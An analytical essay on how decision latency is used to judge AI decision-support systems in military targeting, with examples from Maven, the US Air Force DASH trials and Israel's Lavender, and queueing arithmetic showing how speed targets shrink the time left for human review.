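# When Faster Decisions Become the Measure of Success for AI Decision Support

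## What decision latency is and why organisations try to cut it

Decision latency is the time from a defined starting event, such as the detection of a target, to a decision or action. Militaries, hospitals and trading firms all measure it and buy software to shorten it. Much of that software is decision support, which gathers information, ranks options or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. For example, a system might propose targets to a military headquarters or warn a nurse that a patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

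Organisations that pay for a decision-support system want to know whether it works, and the time it saves is usually the first figure available. But a log of decision times doesn't show whether time was saved because software fetched a file in one second instead of ten minutes, which harms nobody, or because the reviewer stopped reading the file.

### The two ends of the clock

Latency is the time between a start event and an end event, so it depends on which two events someone chooses. In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck at 10:00, image-recognition software flags it at 10:04, an officer approves a strike at 10:11, and a gun fires at 10:16. The latency is sixteen minutes from filming to firing, twelve from flagging to firing, and eleven from filming to approval. A contractor who stopped measuring from filming to firing and measured from flagging to approval instead could report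 a fall from sixteen minutes to seven without changing the equipment.

The customary clocks in the three fields differ in scale by a factor of many millions, and each leaves something important outside.

| Setting | Clock starts | Clock stops | Usual scale | Outside the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | A sensor or analyst detects the target | A weapon engages it | Minutes | Age of the earlier intelligence; assessment after the strike |
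| Emergency care | The patient arrives | Treatment begins | Minutes to hours | Delay between first symptoms and arrival; whether the diagnosis was right |
| Electronic trading | Market data reach the firm | The firm's order leaves | Millionths of a second or less | Whether the trade made money |

In targeting, decision latency covers most of what militaries call the kill chain: finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing a target. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, a 2023 US Naval Postgraduate School study by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides those six stages into 28 functions. Initial detection is the first and the attack is the twenty-third. The functions between them include validating the detection, validating the target and verifying the rules of engagement. Those after the attack include confirming the impact and evaluating the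 result. The functions overlap and repeat in practice, but the list shows that decision latency includes the time spent on every check of the target and excludes the time spent finding out what the weapon hit.

Official claims about speed often omit the start and end points of the interval being measured. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in May that AI-enabled systems, including the Maven Smart System, had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He was describing Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims may well be true, since they probably refer to different intervals. But Stanley didn't say when either interval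 started or ended, so people outside the Pentagon can't tell whether the "seconds" include a human approval or only a software step before it.

### Throughput, automation bias and proxies

People often confuse latency with throughput, the number of decisions completed per unit of time. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reports that one European general wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. That is one every 29 seconds on average, yet any single target could still spend a week in preparation. Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the number of cases in process in a steady flow equals throughput multiplied by average latency. A headquarters that handles 3,000 targets a day and takes an average of two days on each therefore has 6,000 files open. It can raise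 throughput without cutting latency by hiring more people to work in parallel. Stanley contrasted the present system with Iraq and Afghanistan, where doing more meant adding people.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output without enough independent checking. Someone may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Skipping the checks saves time, so an organisation that looks only at latency will see automation bias as an improvement.

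The difficulty is that latency is a proxy measure, an easily counted quantity that stands in for the result an organisation wants, such as a general striking the right targets or a hospital keeping patients alive. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a proxy tends to become a worse guide once people have to meet a target for it, because they find ways to hit the number without delivering the result. This can happen without cheating. Doctors required to give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival can meet the rule in good faith by treating before they are sure of the diagnosis. Goodhart's law does not specify how large the effect will be, and where the proxy closely tracks the result, as it does when every minute of delay destroys tissue, pressure on the number may do mostly good.

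### The case for speed

Organisations still have good reason to want faster decisions. According to *What is the kill chain*, a public explainer from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the steps from an observer's sighting to opening fire could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer when soldiers coordinated them by hand. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers between 10 and 13 kilometres in that time. Even if the observer identified the truck correctly, the shell will land on an empty road or on whoever has since arrived there. Tollast and colleagues note that analysts in Ukraine came to depend on intercepted signals to locate moving targets because satellite information reached them too late.

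Military doctrine classes the extreme cases as time-sensitive targets, which offer only a limited window of opportunity. Commanders must either give them priority or, as Tollast and colleagues put it, accept more risk. Ordinary targeting therefore already involves trading caution for time, even without AI. For Ukraine, the pressure comes from a larger enemy that is also trying to decide faster. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the country's Defense Artificial Intelligence Center, told the Associated Press that deciding faster than the enemy was a matter of survival.

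Defenders have even less choice, because the attacker decides when to strike. A ship's crew controls few of the factors that determine how much time it has, which Johnson and colleagues list as the speed of the threat, the range of the sensors and weapons, the geometry of the engagement and the number of threats arriving together.

Delay also matters in medicine and trading. When a clot causes a stroke, brain tissue keeps dying while the artery stays blocked, so a correct diagnosis may save much less of it if it comes an hour late. In trading, the price that justified an order can disappear before the order reaches the exchange. In all these settings delay is itself an error, and a reviewer who takes twice as long to be slightly more certain may be doing harm.

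The strength of that argument depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an officer who decides after one minute is right 80% of the time, and one who decides after ten minutes is right 95% of the time, but half of the real targets have gone by then. Count a correct strike as a gain of 1 and a wrong strike as a loss of *c*, the same at either time. Deciding at one minute then yields 0.8 − 0.2*c* on average, and deciding at ten minutes yields 0.475 − 0.05*c*. The quick decision is better only when *c* is below about 2.2, that is, when a wrong strike does less than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. These figures are made up, but the better choice depends on *c* in real cases too, and latency does not measure it.

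In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, under severe time pressure, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Johnson and colleagues open their study with this case as an example of how hard such decisions are. Engaging the aircraft faster would not have improved the outcome.

### Why time is so convenient to measure

Software records the time of events as it runs, so the latency of every decision is available immediately, with almost no extra work, in a unit that a minister and a sergeant both understand. Latency is also easy to compare from month to month and between headquarters.

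Establishing whether a decision was correct takes much more work than measuring its latency. Tollast and colleagues describe assessment after a strike as part of the targeting cycle, since planners need to know whether an operation had its intended effect before they repeat it or try something else. Physical damage is easier to assess than whether the people in a building were correctly identified, which can take months to emerge and sometimes never does. Hospitals have a milder form of the same problem. Laboratory results may arrive days after treatment began, and when a patient recovers after taking an unnecessary drug, nobody has a reason to review the decision. Traders have it easier, since the market soon shows whether a trade lost money. In targeting and medicine, at least, the hardest errors to find are wrong rejections, because nobody assesses, for example, a strike that did not happen.

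Stanley's testimony shows the effect on reporting. He told Congress that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets and gave before-and-after figures for time, but he didn't say how many strikes hit the wrong target. The omission was not necessarily evasive, since the count and the times were available within weeks and a reliable error rate probably was not.

Militaries say they want more than speed. They usually call the goal "decision advantage", which Tollast and colleagues define as making more and better decisions than the enemy, at a faster rate. A log is enough to measure the number and rate of decisions, but finding out whether they were better requires an investigation. Tollast and colleagues also argue that the focus on speed appears to be a common factor in many of the frictions they found in modern targeting.

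### Latency becomes an official measure

The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, made cycle time part of its policy on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. The strategy centres on seven lead projects, ranging from drone swarms to a chatbot service for three million staff. Hegseth directed Stanley's office to establish "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for all seven, and to make them a focus of its monthly reports to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He wanted the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not explain what he meant by alignment.

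Deployment velocity concerns how quickly AI reaches its users, not how quickly they make decisions with it. This was the part Hegseth stressed in public. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of a speech at SpaceX, Lopez reports that Hegseth gave the office 30 days to define those metrics and called them the new benchmarks for programmes across the department. Operational cycle time sounds closer to decision latency, but Hegseth's memorandum does not define it, and it is hard to imagine a definition that would suit both a drone swarm and an office chatbot.

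For one of the seven projects, a press release suggests what would probably be timed. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders "within seconds". Officials also promise to cut the time needed to identify a critical development and act on it. The first interval ends when options appear on a screen, while the second includes what the commander does next. The department says that commanders will remain in charge of every decision, so a target for the first interval need not reduce their time to think, but a target for the second could.

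In the same memorandum, Hegseth called for metrics of system usage and mission impact as well as speed, and wrote that future funding decisions would rest principally on usage and impact. On paper, then, a project that is fast but achieves nothing should lose its funding. How well this guards against rewarding speed alone depends on how the metrics are defined, and the memorandum does not define them. Mission impact could include wrong strikes and civilian deaths, or it could mean only targets hit. Usage, like speed, is a proxy, because it rises whether people rely on a system for good reasons or bad ones.

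The emphasis on speed also appears in the military services' plans. The Department of the Air Force (2026) aligned its AI strategy with the January memorandum, and its first listed aim is to accelerate the kill chain by shortening the time from sensor to shooter. The department does write, a few lines earlier, that advantage depends on the speed and quality of decisions.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence goes further than the Americans, calling the time from detection to engagement the primary measure of overall battlefield effectiveness in the country's circumstances. It says that AI saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching images and video for signs of the enemy, and that its recognition software identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time. It publishes no figure for how often the software wrongly marks something as enemy equipment. The ministry also says that a human makes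 the final decision to engage, and that the potential consequences of an error limit how much autonomy a system gets.

In *Targeting at Machine Speed* (2025), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, retired US Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi calls time the most compelling performance metric for AI in targeting. This is his own view, not the Army's. He attaches three conditions: commanders must remain the final arbiters of lethal force, AI should not replace judgements of proportionality or military necessity, and doctrine should fix the points at which a human has to intervene. An army could score well on time while breaking all three.

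Crifasi presents the claim as a lesson of academic research but cites no specific study for it. The one study he discusses at length is the naval work by Johnson and colleagues, who scored how well eight AI methods suited each of the 28 kill-chain functions and described their own scoring as subjective. Such scores can help an engineer choose a technique, but they are not evidence that time is the best way to judge the system once soldiers are using it.

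## How a speed target changes the design of a decision system

Suppose a targeting staff spends 60 minutes preparing each case and 10 minutes reviewing it. Review then makes up 14% of the total time. If AI cuts preparation to 1 minute, the whole decision takes 11 minutes and review makes up 91% of it, even though the review itself hasn't changed. Halving the remaining preparation time would save 30 seconds, while halving review would save 5 minutes.

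Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part used to take. Even if preparation were instant, the 10-minute review would remain, so automating preparation alone can make this staff at most seven times faster. A commander who demands a tenfold improvement wants the whole decision in 7 minutes, which means cutting at least 3 minutes from the review. This can happen even if nobody wants a weaker review, because a manager trying to save more time looks at the longest step, which is the human review once the machine steps are fast.

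AI may reduce two stages of US air strike planning mostly to human review. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the 72-hour cycle in which planners choose targets, match them with weapons and aircraft, and write the orders. Writing the orders takes about 6 hours. The study predicts that AI would make this a "push-button operation", leaving only the time people need to review and approve the result. Assigning aircraft to missions now takes 12 to 18 hours and might take only a few, presumably spent mostly on review and revision, since software could produce the schedule in minutes. These are forecasts for a system that does not exist yet, but if they are right, anyone who later wants to shorten either stage will have little left to cut except human review.

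Commanders could also use the saved time for more review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make this point about ammunition deliveries, where faster planning would let staff either respond sooner or examine plans for longer than they can now. The staff in the example above could double its review to 20 minutes and still finish in 21 minutes instead of 70. Measured by latency alone, that would look almost twice as bad as the 11-minute version.

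### Design choices that save time

Designers can shorten the human step by changing what the reviewer has to do, without asking anyone to read faster. The common ways of doing this all have good uses, but they can also remove a step that served as a check without being documented as one.

One way to meet a speed target is to run checks in parallel. A 6-minute legal check and an 8-minute weapons check take 14 minutes one after the other and 8 minutes side by side. But the lawyer may then give an opinion before anyone knows how large the bomb will be, and the legal opinion can depend on its size. Air planners already overlap their work. In the standard timeline, they begin choosing weapons 12 hours before the target list is final. Shared software could make this safer by notifying everyone at once when a target changes, if the change also reopens any approval that depended on the old version.

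A ranked list saves the reviewer from searching for options, but the reviewer may never see those that the software ranked low or left out, and so may not compare them with the ones at the top. A list can also include options that the reviewer would not have considered. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes a staff sergeant, Jacob Mucheberger, whose first thought when he needed sensors on something was a reconnaissance aircraft. Working on problems that included other services' equipment made him consider satellites, which would not put a crew in danger. Some of the tools in that trial also gave reasons for their rankings. DefenseScoop reports that this made users more confident, which is useful only if they were more confident in the right answers.

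With a preselected default, the software fills in the first option or drafts the order. The user can confirm it with one click, while disagreeing takes more work. The user also no longer has to form a view before seeing the software's suggestion. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, should keep an ammunition order permanently drafted for a commander to review and send. They rightly count the end of manual retyping as a gain, because people make mistakes when they copy data. But a clerk may also catch errors while retyping, such as a grid reference that lies in the wrong town.

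Stanley told Congress that analysts used to swivel between eight disconnected screens, and that Maven now gives everyone from field operators to the President a single display, or "single-pane-of-glass". A shared record prevents mistakes caused by outdated copies. Air planners, for example, keep copies of the target list in spreadsheets and slides at different headquarters, and if a target moves to the no-strike list, someone with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. But an analyst with two screens can see that two sources disagree, or that one of them is years old. A merged display that reduces both to a single icon hides the disagreement unless the designers put the source and date beside it.

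Batch approval lets one person accept many cases with a single action, without reviewing each one separately. The daily air tasking order is already a batch. It covers all flights for 24 hours, in a cycle that routinely handles hundreds of targets. A commander can sign it responsibly because many people have worked through the individual missions while preparing it. Software that assembles the order automatically removes some of those people and the checking they did, even if checking was never their official job.

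A commander can cut the measured review time to zero by approving in advance the conditions under which a system may act, because the review then happens before timing starts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles automatically once operators had switched that mode on. There may be no better arrangement when a missile is seconds away, but it removes the check on whether the case at hand is one the commander had in mind.

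### When a reviewer can no longer check

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, uses the same logic to argue for more speed. The writer argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and interpreting to almost nothing but can't shorten human deliberation, so the speed of a decision depends on the person making it. The writer wants people to keep making most defence decisions, with an exception for a narrow class. The clearest case is cyber defence, where an attacker's software may exploit a flaw while the defender's repair is still awaiting human approval.

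The article argues that a person reviewing a machine-made target list doesn't have time to read all the intelligence the software processed. They can check whether the targets look roughly as expected and catch obvious mistakes, but they can't confirm that the reasoning was right without redoing the analysis, which would lose much of the software's benefit. The article concludes that an organisation should slow the system or narrow its scope until real review is possible, or else admit that the decision is effectively automatic. In that case, more of the responsibility falls on those who built and tested the system and set its permissions.

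An example from the same article does not involve AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired Americans, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' changes. According to ProPublica's reporting in 2025, the escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering. An American entered every change, as the rules required, but in practice the escorts did not meaningfully review them.

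Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include several of these dangers in a list of six operational risks:

- People who hand mental work to software may think less critically.
- They may fall into automation bias.
- Leaders may press for still less time and fewer people in each decision.
- Staff may spend less time cross-checking information.
- The system may receive poor data, or data unlike those used to train it.
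- The AI may fail in ways that no tool can yet reliably detect.

The pressure on review time and staff arises because AI does not speed up every step equally. Leaders who see information arrive in seconds may underestimate how long a complex judgement still takes. A headquarters that has cut its staff to match may also struggle to carry on when the software fails. Cross-checking should in principle be easier with everything in one place, but there is a danger that officers will assume the system has already done it.

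Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to adopt far more of this software, so hostility to it doesn't explain their list. But the list describes possible problems and relies partly on research on other uses of AI. They report no measurements of how much checking officers did before and after a headquarters adopted Maven. They suggest better interfaces, training and certification to address automation bias, and call for continuous testing of the systems in use.

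### How the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, is the best-documented case of a military unit building such a system around efficiency. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), an earlier CSET study, describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

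Maven combines data from satellites and other sensors, uses image recognition to highlight possible targets, and passes each case from analysts to commanders, then to the firing unit, then back to analysts who assess the damage. The Corps's first experiment, in August 2020, did not go very well, and one soldier said bluntly early on that the technology didn't work. Developers then worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, timed to match military exercises. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

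General Michael Kurilla, who then led the Corps, judged the two colonels in charge by "the efficiency of targeting" rather than by whether the software met its development milestones. This helped because his developers could drop an idea that failed in an exercise, whereas a team that has to deliver planned features will deliver them whether or not they help. Probasco recommends that other leaders also hold teams to measures of effectiveness. But efficiency is only part of effectiveness. It compares output with the time and people needed to produce it, so a unit can become more efficient even if it is striking the wrong targets.

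In Maven's best-known result, the Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people produce what 2,000 did, each accounts for a hundred times as much output, but not necessarily a hundred times as much reviewing, because many of the 2,000 presumably spent their days finding, copying and passing on information. It is unknown how many of them also caught mistakes.

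It is also unclear what "matched" covers. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell, explaining that it would not be appropriate to publish details of a system still in operational use. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy who was hiding, while the Corps developed its methods in exercises. The comparison is good evidence that software can replace a lot of clerical labour, but much weaker evidence that 20 people can check targets as well as 2,000 did.

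The Corps did monitor quality. A contractor tested the algorithms continuously. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched off algorithms that had got worse. So judging a team by efficiency need not make its members careless. Still, those soldiers knew what good output looked like, and engineers often worked beside them. By May 2026 Maven had more than 50,000 users, and probably not all of them have the same experience or help.

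### The US Air Force's planning trials

Maven's results come from a working system whose details are secret. The US Air Force has been more open about a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software companies have about two weeks to build tools for one part of air battle management, and military crews try them in simulated combat in Las Vegas.

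The second sprint, DASH 2, took place in July 2025 and dealt with choosing a weapon for a target that others had already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team first watched crews do the job unaided, then built their tools and tested them in 45-minute simulations. The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. In the official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the unaided crews. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing a single algorithm in one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

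When the number of options rises thirtyfold at equal accuracy, so does the number of wrong options. How much harm this does depends largely on whether the wrong options appear near the top of the list.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran the trial, was more guarded when he spoke to reporters soon afterwards. He said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in 16 minutes, but that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He said two weeks had not been long enough to build in all the checks and balances, and that a person would have to confirm each plan for the foreseeable future.

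Claude and Henley can both be right, because people also make mistakes and an error rate equal to theirs may still be high. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Anyone would reject a plan to send a tank on an air mission, but rejecting the infrared weapon requires a reviewer to know how its sensor works and look up the weather.

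The reported gain in speed also depends on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Claude's figures of 16 minutes and eight seconds work out to 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense divided the times by the number of plans to get 400. None of these figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the machines' plans.

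That time could change the result. An operator who receives ten plans after eight seconds and spends 95 seconds checking each one needs 16 minutes, as long as the unaided crew. An operator who checks only the best three can spend more than five minutes on each in the same time. Either operator might well end up with a better plan than the unaided crew, but would be no faster.

### What the 97% figure means

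In DASH 3, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from seven teams had the harder task of producing whole courses of action, such as a plan for an air strike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems could produce plans in less than a minute and that the best machine solutions were 97% "viable and tactically valid". Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard. The machines did better on both quality and speed here, which counts against the claim that faster planning must be worse.

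Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare as well as aircraft, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. A crew working on familiar tasks with its own equipment would probably do better than 48%, although tired people also face unfamiliar problems in real wars.

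Before the timing began, developers at the company behind the 97% tool had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed, or build software that does it reliably.

The Air Force judged which plans were viable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who the judges were, how many plans they examined, or whether they knew which came from a machine. The last point matters because neatly formatted plans can look more competent than they are. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which Henley defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Some of the 3% of plans that failed would seem to fit that definition, so Ohlund probably meant something narrower, such as invented facts.

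Checking time is as unclear here as it was in DASH 2. The 19 minutes include the thinking people do while planning, but the machine's one minute appears to cover only producing the plan. If a person then spends ten minutes checking it, the total is 11 minutes, which would still save 42% of the time. That is a large gain, but well short of the "up to 90%" in Henley's account.

A best-in-class figure is also weaker evidence because it describes only the top scorer among several tools. Suppose seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 80% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The top score would average nearly 90% through luck alone. Luck of that size can't explain a gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect the winner to do somewhat worse next time. The Air Force compared its best tool with typical human performance and did not publish scores for the other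 tools or for the best crew. Ohlund also didn't say that the most accurate tool was the one that was up to 90% faster. In his view, none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that units can carry out. If software performed all 13 in sequence with 97% reliability at each, and errors were independent, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors. People who check the work between steps can stop an error from reaching later steps, but each check adds latency.

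The Air Force has begun to join the steps together. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes a larger trial it ran in May 2026, in which software from different companies identified objects, matched them with weapons or other means of response, and generated courses of action in a single workflow. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a task that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier could now be done five or six times in that period. This is one officer's impression, but unlike the earlier figures, it seems to cover people and software working together until the task is done. By that measure the gain is about five- or sixfold, far less than 400-fold. Ohlund reported a significant acceleration in decisions before the analysis of the data was finished.

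At a later sprint in 2026, Air Force researchers went further and displayed results during the trial. One of them explains in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that companies and operators could see "process execution metrics" for each run, with and without the new tools. Henley does not list those metrics or give figures for viability or errors.

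## How workload and deadlines set the time for human review

The Air Force's published figures don't show how long anyone spent checking the machines' plans. Even without a log, an outsider can often work out the most time reviewers could have had, because it depends only on the number of reviewers and the number of cases they receive.

Three reviewers together have 180 minutes of working time each hour, so if 60 cases arrive each hour, they can spend at most three minutes on each, on average. In general, average review time can't exceed the number of reviewers divided by the arrival rate, or half that if two people must examine every case. A team can exceed this limit for a while by letting a backlog grow. After that it has to review faster, leave some cases unreviewed or add reviewers, which is why some laws cap the number of cases one person may review in a day. Actual review times will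 fall below the limit because reviewers also answer the phone, consult each other and take breaks.

### One thousand decisions an hour

The US Army's goal for Maven of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour works out to one every 3.6 seconds, the figure given in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. This interval equals the time available for each decision only if one person makes them all.

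Public accounts differ on whether one person would make all 1,000 decisions. Probasco says Army leaders hoped that "firing units" would make them, which suggests many people. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the same goal as helping "a commander" to process them. If 20 people, the size of the Corps's targeting cell, worked separately and did nothing else, they would each have 72 seconds per case. If two people had to review each case, they would each have 36 seconds.

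Probasco counts targets that units dismiss as well as those they choose, which makes the goal more plausible. The ceiling applies to the average time per case, so reviewers can spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. Suppose the 20 people dismiss 900 cases in 20 seconds each. That takes five of their 20 combined working hours and leaves nine minutes for each of the remaining 100 cases. But this works only if a reviewer can tell within 20 seconds which cases need nine minutes. It also requires enough easy cases, and there will be few if software has already filtered out the obvious non-targets.

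### Waiting and deadlines

A throughput goal doesn't limit how long any one target may wait, so commanders also set deadlines. According to Vision of Humanity, General John Jumper, the head of US Air Combat Command, wanted in 2000 to cut the time to destroy a newly found target to "single-digit minutes". A deadline like this puts more pressure on review than the ceiling alone would suggest, because cases spend part of that time waiting for a reviewer.

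Queueing theory gives a simple way to estimate the wait. Suppose cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (strictly, they follow an exponential distribution). The average time from a case's arrival to the decision is then 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the number of cases the reviewer could finish in an hour of uninterrupted work and *λ* is the number that arrive in an hour.

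With 50 cases an hour and reviews that average 60 seconds, *μ* is 60 and a case takes an average of one tenth of an hour, or six minutes, including five minutes of waiting and one of review. The reviewer is idle for an average of ten minutes an hour but can't save that time for when several cases arrive together.

Latency grows very quickly as the reviewer approaches full capacity. At 55 cases an hour the average doubles to 12 minutes, at 58 it reaches half an hour, and at 60 the queue grows without limit. Software that finds 10% more targets could therefore double the latency even if the reviewer works as before.

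If a commander wants an average total time of two minutes, *μ* has to rise to 80 with one reviewer, which means cutting the average review to 45 seconds. The commander could instead add a second reviewer who takes cases from the same queue. The average total time is then the average review time divided by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the share of time each reviewer is busy. Here *ρ* is 42%, so the average total time is about 73 seconds if the review time stays the same. The two reviewers could lengthen their reviews to an average of 81 seconds and still meet the two-minute target.

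| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Average review | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 60 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 1 | 60 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 50 | 1 | 45 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 2 | 60 seconds | 73 seconds |
| 50 | 2 | 81 seconds | Just under 2 minutes |

A two-minute deadline leaves less time for review if it applies to nearly every case rather than to the average. In the one-reviewer model, when the average is two minutes, about 37% of cases take longer. To have 95% of cases decided within two minutes, the reviewer would need to average about 26 seconds per case.

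Real queues don't follow the model exactly. If every review took precisely 60 seconds, the six-minute average would fall to three and a half minutes. But targets often arrive in bursts, for example after a satellite passes over, and bursts make queues longer. Still, under any realistic pattern of arrivals, a reviewer with little spare time will have a long queue.

Each of the two reviewers in the example is idle for 35 minutes of every hour, so a manager trying to save on staff could reasonably conclude that one is enough. Removing one brings the average time back to six minutes, and the remaining reviewer would have to cut reviews to 45 seconds to meet the two-minute target. An organisation that insists on both staff cuts and latency targets will therefore probably get shorter reviews, especially if it doesn't measure review time.

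Military writers often call the human reviewer a bottleneck. A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, writes that at the tempo of recent American operations, a human in the loop has become a bottleneck rather than a decision-maker. The contributor expects commanders to supervise and intervene instead of originating every decision. The description is accurate in queueing terms, but adding a second reviewer would also relieve the bottleneck.

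Adding people shortens the wait for a review but not the review itself, so it can't help a ship's crew with ten seconds to respond to a missile. Trained analysts are also scarce. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that he favours AI in target selection because his forces often left a lot of information unused for lack of analysts to process it. Software that prepares the information can free analysts to review more cases, but it can also add more cases than they can review in the time saved.

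### Lavender and the 20-second review

Few people with direct knowledge have described how long they spend on a target. The Conversation's *Gaza war* quotes the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who found that a Maven operator could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without the system. At 80 an hour, the operator has an average of at most 45 seconds for each target, instead of two minutes. The usual pace may be well below what an operator could do, and other people may have examined the targets before or afterwards.

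The best-known figure for review time comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who said that he or she normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure that the target was male. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed this officer and five others, all of whom had served in the war in Gaza. The six described Lavender as an AI system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. According to Abraham, officers did not have to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone or examine the raw intelligence, although the army knew that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

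The 20-second figure is one anonymous officer's account of their own habit, so it may not be typical. But what the officer checked matters more than how long it took. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman the software marked by mistake, but it cannot catch a wrongly marked man, even if the officer spends ten minutes on it.

The number of names does not by itself explain such a short review. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 would take about 206 hours, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish the ten-minute reviews in less than two weeks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the same think tank (RUSI) as the study by Tollast and colleagues, suggests that checks took under a minute probably because of a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce many targets and tired analysts. Abraham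 also quotes a 2021 book by an Israeli brigadier general, whom he identifies as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200. The general wanted a machine to resolve the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. In a longer account, the IDF (2024) says an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The military updated that account in October 2026, but it still contains no review times.

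Some of the disagreement may come from comparing rules with practice, since a directive can require an independent examination that a hurried officer skips. The 20 seconds may also have covered only a final signature after an analyst had done the real review, although Abraham's sources describe an army that relied almost completely on the software. The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender marked people as targets. Records of what officers opened and for how long would do more to settle the matter than another statement of the rules.

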